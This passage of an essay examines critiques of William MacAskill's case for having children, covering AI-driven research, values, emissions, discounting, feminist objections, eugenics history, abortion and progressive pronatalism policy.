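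The strength of the argument depends partly on how much research AI will do by the time a child born now grows up. A child born at the end of 2026 will turn 25 at the end of 2051. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up AI research and finds their performance uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Jones accepts that AI could keep living standards rising even as the population declines, and has also written that it could "augment or even replace people as researchers". The value of an extra child depends heavily on which of these happens. If AI systems did nine times as much research as people and the two efforts added together, one more human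 researcher would speed up progress by only a tenth as much as before. If AI instead made each human researcher more productive, an extra child could contribute more than in the past. Replacement looks more likely for a growing share of the work, so the remaining benefit of having more children is mostly insurance against AI progress stalling or governments restricting it. That is a much weaker case than MacAskill's claim that the risk of stagnation alone makes having more children good for the long term.

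### Passing on values

MacAskill also hopes that some children will improve society's morals. His main example of what individuals can do is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks depended on campaigners and was not made inevitable by economic change. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the campaigners made abolition happen sooner, but doubts that slavery would still be widespread today without them. Plant makes a similar point about other rights movements, in which many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. Plant adds that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is a short time compared with the million years MacAskill's book considers.

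Parents can influence their children's values but don't determine them. If children always copied their parents' values, opinion could shift only when some groups had more children than others, and abolitionism spread far too quickly for differences in birth rates to explain. The book's notes on religion suggest that birth rates and persuasion both matter. The sociologist Rodney Stark found that Mormon families were large enough to make up for deaths and departures, but most Mormons were converts. Eric Kaufmann argues that growth through births tends to last longer, because groups that convert people quickly often lose them quickly too.

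A group's growth therefore depends on both how many children its members have and how many of those children stay in the group. If couples have four children and 60% keep their parents' values, the group grows by a fifth each generation. Groups with cruel values can grow in the same way. An extra child with average values doesn't change the balance of opinion, so parents who count on moral progress have to assume that their child's values will be better than average. Most parents probably do assume this, though some of them are wrong. A larger population has more potential reformers and more potential tyrants. Schliesser points out that most of MacAskill's own examples of values that lasted a very long time resulted from conquest.

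### Emissions and the limits to growth

MacAskill has to weigh these benefits against the harm a child does. Wynes and Nicholas estimated in 2017 that having one fewer child saves about 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. They assigned each parent half of the child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and so on, then spread the total over the parent's lifetime. Over 80 years this comes to about 4,700 tonnes, more than seven times what one person would emit in the same period at MacAskill's own rate of about 8 tonnes a year.

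The climate researchers John Halstead and Johannes Ackva object that this estimate ignores the likely fall in future emissions. If a child's emissions began at 8 tonnes a year and fell steadily to zero over 30 years, they would total 120 tonnes, and later descendants would add none. Halstead and Ackva also argue that in a country with a credible net-zero target, such as Britain, one more resident should make almost no difference to total emissions. That depends on the government meeting its target, and if it does, other people have to cut their emissions further to offset the extra resident's. Still, it is more reasonable to expect emissions per person to fall than to assume they will stay constant for generations. The true figure is probably far below 58.6 tonnes a year, though it isn't zero.

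Carbon is only part of the environmental case against having more children. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Read and Torres say that humanity has already crossed six of nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists think the Earth's systems remain safe for us. They want lower birth rates and an economy that stops expanding. They also object to the word "stagnation" because they think it makes any alternative to growth sound like failure. They argue that a steady state would still involve many kinds of change.

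These views conflict less than they seem to. MacAskill mainly worries that technology will stop advancing, and a society could use fewer resources while continuing to invent. A world stuck with 1920s technology would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, so stagnation can be unsustainable too. The main disagreement is over whether new technology makes the world safer. Read and Torres would rather halt dangerous research, including work on artificial general intelligence, than rely on further inventions to control it. If governments could enforce such bans, slower progress would be much less worrying. However, fewer births would do little for the climate in the near term, because the UN doesn't expect the world's population to peak until the 2080s, long after emissions need to fall.

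### How far ahead can anyone see?

The bioethicist James Hughes thinks it is pointless to plan for the distant future. In a 2024 talk published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, he argues that social and natural systems are too complex to predict, that people's values will change and that futurists have a poor record. He therefore gives benefits less weight the later they come, reaching zero in 2100. A benefit in 2035 counts six times as much as the same benefit in 2080. He still supports making parenthood easier, because he expects people alive this century to be better off if populations age and shrink more slowly, but he adds that automation might reduce that benefit.

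Hughes's cut-off of 2100 is too strict, since a child born in 2026 would be only 74 by then and it would be odd to ignore the rest of that life. He also concedes that his result depends mostly on the assumption of complete ignorance by 2100. But his doubts apply more strongly to births than to some other longtermist causes. Preventing a nuclear war is almost certainly good for later generations, even if nobody can say by how much. An extra person might help to cure a disease or to create one, and the further ahead we look, the less reason we have to expect that person's effects to be good on balance. The most predictable benefits come within a few decades, when a child born now will be paying taxes and today's adults will be old.

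## Is the argument pronatalist, and is that a fault?

Reviewers who call MacAskill's argument pronatalist tend to treat three charges as one. They say that he encourages people to have children, that he puts moral pressure on women, and that his reasoning opens the way for governments to manage the size and make-up of the population. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a state can pay people to have children without telling anyone that childlessness is selfish, and a philosopher can praise parenthood without wanting any policy to promote it.

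Definitions of pronatalism differ along the same lines. The journalist Elizabeth Bruenig calls it the principle that having children is good and that society should promote it. In Signs' podcast conversation *Pronatalism*, Nandita Bajaj, who directs the NGO Population Balance, describes it as cultural and institutional pressure on people, primarily women, to have children. The demographer Leslie Root finds Bruenig's definition too rosy. In Spectre's *Non-natalism* (2026), Root uses the word for the belief that birth rates are too low and that policies must raise them.

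### Encouraging births

By Bruenig's definition, MacAskill is close to a pronatalist, since he thinks having children is good and advises readers to consider it. Kirkus Reviews picked out his hope that children with good values can become "change makers who help create a better future". *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* accuses longtermists of "favoring ever-more births" and of presenting this as edgy, when most people already treat having children as a central aim in life. But MacAskill was writing for readers who had heard that having children is bad for the planet. His encouragement is mild, and it is a fault only if children don't bring the benefits he describes or if praising parenthood does harm.

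It is less clear whether MacAskill is advising couples or governments. In the comments under Schliesser's review, Quiggin wrote that he had taken him to be talking about public policy, but agreed that the book was a bit ambiguous. The ambiguity arises because the book combines practical advice for individual readers with an argument about stagnation that concerns the world's population, which no reader can noticeably change.

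*Effective Altruists Need Not Be Pronatalist Longtermists* (2024), a paper in Public Affairs Quarterly, attributes to MacAskill the view that we should ensure the future is very well populated, assuming it will contain more good than bad. The paper objects that this view leaves out moral considerations that most people would endorse. It proposes a "critical benefit theory", under which effective altruists can focus on preventing and relieving serious harms to the future people who will actually exist, without intensive pronatalism.

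Suppose a donor can either spare 1,000 future people a serious harm or bring about 1,000 extra happy lives. If preventing serious harm comes first, the donor should do that rather than enlarge the population, but this priority doesn't make the extra lives worthless. In the earlier notation, it increases *O*, the value of what parents could have done instead, but only something like the intuition of neutrality would reduce *W*, the value of the child's own life, to zero. Even someone who puts preventing harm first has a reason to welcome some births, because a child who grows up to develop a vaccine also prevents serious harm to actual future people.

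The label "pronatalist longtermism" also blurs the difference between having many future people and having large families. A steady population of 8 billion people who live for 80 years has 100 million births a year. Over a million years, that adds up to 100 trillion people without any population growth. Birth rates would have to settle at replacement level rather than stay below it, but the total depends mostly on how long humanity lasts.

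### Moral pressure on women

Feminists have historical reasons to distrust moral arguments for having children. In Ms. Magazine's *‘Progressive Pronatalism’ Is an Oxymoron* (2025), Bajaj draws on an interview with the writer Angela Saini to trace pronatalist norms to the city-states and empires that arose about 5,000 years ago. Their rulers wanted larger populations to strengthen the state and outnumber rivals. Because childbirth was dangerous and raising children was hard, these societies praised and enforced motherhood and punished women who avoided it.

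In a paper on the politics of existential risk, Alex McLaughlin, an academic critic of longtermism, wrote that rejecting neutrality seems to commit people to "a moralism about procreative choice", which is hard to reconcile with basic feminist commitments. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell cited this line in *The No Duty → No Good Fallacy* as an example of a bad argument he often meets. The argument is that creating happy lives can't be good, because if it were, everyone would have a duty to have as many children as possible.

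Chappell responds with a comparison to kidney donation. Saving the life of someone on dialysis is clearly good, yet nobody has a duty to give up a kidney, because that is too much to demand. Pregnancy is arguably even more demanding, without counting the work of raising the child. So the lack of a duty to have children doesn't show that there is nothing good about having them.

McLaughlin replied in the comments that Chappell was arguing against the wrong claim, since the paper never mentioned a duty. McLaughlin uses "moralise" to mean judging a decision morally when such judgement is out of place. If happy lives add value, then there is a moral reason for a woman to have a child before anyone has considered her circumstances, preferences or plans. Chappell answered that a feminist in good standing could easily accept that such a reason exists.

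McLaughlin then conceded that "basic" may have been too strong, but maintained the political point that moralised views of procreation have helped to subordinate women. McLaughlin argued that longtermists are offering a view about what society as a whole should prioritise, so they should want people to treat having children as morally good in thought and action. Chappell agreed that they should want this, and said the same of kidney donation and adoption, but held that all these decisions should be entirely up to the individual. He also argued that if people have responded to a moral truth by treating women badly, the fault lies in their response. McLaughlin took no position on whether neutrality is true, but remained worried about an influential movement teaching people that having children is morally good.

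Chappell is right about the logic, although his explanation may be incomplete. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes a woman, Hiroko, who can have an extremely happy child or no child and will be equally content either way. Most people would say she may still choose to have no child. Her contentment isn't at stake, so the burden on her can't be the whole reason she is free to refuse. Chappell could appeal to her rights over her own body, which don't depend on how she would feel afterwards. Mogensen suggests that increasing wellbeing without making any particular person better off may be the best thing we can do and yet not be obligatory.

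The kidney comparison is weaker as an answer to the political worry. Societies have often shaped women's education, work and marriages around the expectation that they will have children, and no comparable expectation exists for kidney donation. A campaign for births therefore adds to much more existing pressure than a campaign for kidney donation does. This is a reason to be careful about how to make the moral case for having children and whom to address, but it isn't evidence that the case is false.

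MacAskill's text gives limited support to the charge that he pressures people to have children. He offers a moral reason to have them, and on his view that reason applies even to a woman who doesn't want them. But he blames nobody for deciding against children, and he wasn't planning to have any himself at the time. The moralism would remain without his claim about happy lives, because if a child's taxes and inventions help other people, that is also a moral reason to have one, even for someone who accepts neutrality. The carbon argument that MacAskill was answering is harsher about the same private decision, since its strict version makes having even one child impermissible. Anyone who thinks procreation lies outside moral evaluation has to reject both arguments.

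### Schliesser's warning about eugenics and selection

Schliesser's review goes furthest in connecting the argument to population policy. MacAskill writes that there was little secular discussion of population ethics before Parfit. Schliesser replies that this overlooks a long and ugly history. In the seventeenth century William Petty helped make the management of populations more scientific "while terrorizing the Irish", and in the early twentieth century the development of modern statistics, by people such as Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, was intertwined with eugenics. Most earlier writers on population, he says, worried unduly about the quality of other people's children, especially those of the poor, the Irish and the Jews.

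Schliesser thinks the problem is population ethics itself. In his view it encourages "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices", so he isn't surprised that it has repeatedly been entangled with eugenics and race science. He thinks it also encourages calculations that nobody has solid grounds for making. He grants that ignoring population ethics is a population policy too, but says that paying it too much attention does harm. He also doesn't think concern for the long term requires it. People can want civilisation to last so that hunger can be ended, or for the sake of leisure or the arts and sciences, without adding up the wellbeing of possible people.

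Schliesser acknowledges that at first sight MacAskill does better than his predecessors, because he writes mainly about how many people there are rather than which people. But MacAskill also describes children as future taxpayers, builders of infrastructure and sources of ideas, and Schliesser notes that in some political settings people don't see every group's children that way. MacAskill says governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception (p. 188). Schliesser points out that this leaves them free to reward births among favoured groups, or to select for children with favoured traits. He considers such selection realistic because IVF policies often already take account of parental "risk factors" for the child's welfare. MacAskill also recommends voting and political activism without saying how much coercion governments could then use. Schliesser suspects that MacAskill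 is being "strategically, even wisely, silent".

A commenter called engels answered that ethicists in other fields also examine private choices, such as what people buy in environmental ethics and their sex lives in sexual ethics. Either field can become prurient but needn't. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole field is unhealthy. It answers Schliesser's fear about policy less well, because engels justifies these fields by saying that private choices have effects on others that governments "can rightly seek to shape and constrain". Another commenter, steven t johnson, observed that eugenics in practice has meant fewer people deemed the wrong sort, so calling for a smaller population without saying who should have fewer children may not avoid the problem.

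The history can't show that MacAskill's claims are false, and the suspicion of strategic silence is speculation. MacAskill does mention genetically engineering exceptional scientists in his chapter on stagnation, but he expects laws and norms to prevent it. But Schliesser has found a real gap. In the earlier notation, *B*, the good a child does for others, varies from child to child. A government that wanted only to maximise innovation would pay most for births among educated parents in rich countries. Nothing in MacAskill's case for children rules this out, and neither does his defence of abortion and contraception, which protects people who want to avoid having a child. He needs to add a separate principle, for example that any support for parents must go to all of them on the same terms, which is compatible with his argument.

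### Cowen's challenge on subsidies, taxes and abortion

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen asked whether the effective altruism movement should be anti-abortion, given that fewer abortions would mean somewhat more people. MacAskill didn't think so. He said that even if larger families are good, banning abortion or heavily restricting women's reproductive rights is very unlikely to be the best way to get them. Cowen replied that even the 37th-best way could do more good than harm in expectation. Cowen is right about this, because showing that other measures are better doesn't show that restricting abortion is bad.

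Cowen's other claim, that subsidising births and taxing people who don't have children amount to the same policy, is correct in financial terms, though the two may send different messages. If 60 of 100 adults are parents, a $5,000 subsidy for each parent costs $300,000. Taxing all 100 adults equally to fund it takes $3,000 from each, leaving parents $2,000 better off and everyone else $3,000 worse off. The result is the same if the government instead takes $5,000 from each of the 40 people without children and shares the $200,000 equally among all 100 adults.

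A ban on abortion differs from a tax or subsidy because it forces women to continue pregnancies rather than changing the price of a choice. Cowen's reasoning therefore extends from subsidies to taxes, but not to a ban on abortion. MacAskill's comparison with locking up people who don't donate to charity supports the same distinction, and he suggested that something similar probably applies to early-stage abortion. He also said that people have to take different moral perspectives fully into account, which in his case means giving weight to theories that recognise rights as well as to those that add up wellbeing.

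How firmly that answer protects reproductive rights depends on how much weight he gives those theories. If he treats rights as limits that no benefit can override, bans are ruled out. If he weighs rights against other considerations, the protection weakens as the long-term benefit of each birth grows, and his argument about stagnation could make that benefit very large. His position would be safer if he said plainly that the benefits of births never justify forcing anyone to have a child.

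His claim that coercion could be counterproductive has better support. According to the Prindle Institute, restricting abortion and contraception may raise fertility, but the gains don't last and may even reverse as people adapt. Some of his readers have looked for voluntary measures. *A case for voluntary abortion reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes MacAskill's line that future people count and explicitly leaves involuntary measures aside.

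### The dispute over progressive pronatalism

The politics of birth rates has changed since MacAskill's book came out. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order that sought ways to lower the cost of IVF, and in July he signed a law that puts $1,000 into a savings account for each baby born from 2025 to 2028 (Reason, 2025). Some people on the left now want their own answer to falling birth rates. In *Are Children The Future?*, Hughes defends one version, "progressive pronatalism", which combines subsidies for parents with full reproductive freedom.

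Bajaj rejects the combination as a contradiction in terms, in an essay that the website Resilience republished in July 2026. She argues that subsidies meant to raise birth rates treat women's reproductive choices as something to trade for government money, and imply that women owe society babies. She also blames longtermists, and describes Dean Spears, co-author of *After the Spike*, as an adherent of longtermism and effective altruism. Spears founded the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin with $10 million from Elon Musk. That funding is a reason to check the research carefully, but it doesn't settle whether Spears is right. Bajaj's objection about trading choices for money also doesn't apply to subsidies that help parents with the cost of a child they already wanted.

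Root makes the more detailed case. The usual measure of births, the total fertility rate, adds up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year. In the United States it was 1.6 children per woman in 2024. When women postpone having children, the rate drops even if they eventually have just as many. American women now reaching the end of their childbearing years have had about 1.9 to 2 children on average, which has hardly changed in thirty years. Root concludes that American fertility isn't that low, but accepts that completed family size may fall in the coming decades.

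This correction affects the speed of decline more than its direction. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Without immigration, a population that averaged 1.9 would shrink to about 37% of its size over ten generations, and one that averaged 1.6 would shrink to about 7%. Both would eventually have far fewer researchers, so MacAskill's concern about stagnation still applies, though there would be more time to respond. Root's other reply, which addresses that concern more directly, is that low fertility has existed for only a tiny part of human history, under particular economic conditions, and nobody knows whether people will keep choosing small families for centuries.

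Root's main political objection is that policies such as tax credits, paid leave and universal preschool don't raise birth rates by much. She borrows the term "pyrrhic defeat" from the sociologist Philip Cohen, who took it from criminology. There it describes how harsh policing fails to reduce crime and people then use that failure to justify more policing. Root likewise expects politicians to use the failure of modest incentives to justify restrictions on contraception, abortion and women's education. Michigan Public's *As birthrates tumble, some progressives say the left needs to offer ideas* (2026) carries a similar warning, that talk of a crisis "justifies all manner of emergency measures". Root would rather help parents and children because they need help, whatever happens to the birth rate.

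MacAskill sets no target for births, so his advice to individual readers doesn't push governments to keep trying to raise the birth rate when gentle measures fail. His argument about stagnation gives them a reason to do so, because it makes the number of births matter. Childcare and parental leave are safer policies for a longtermist to support, because they help people who already exist even if nobody has an extra child.
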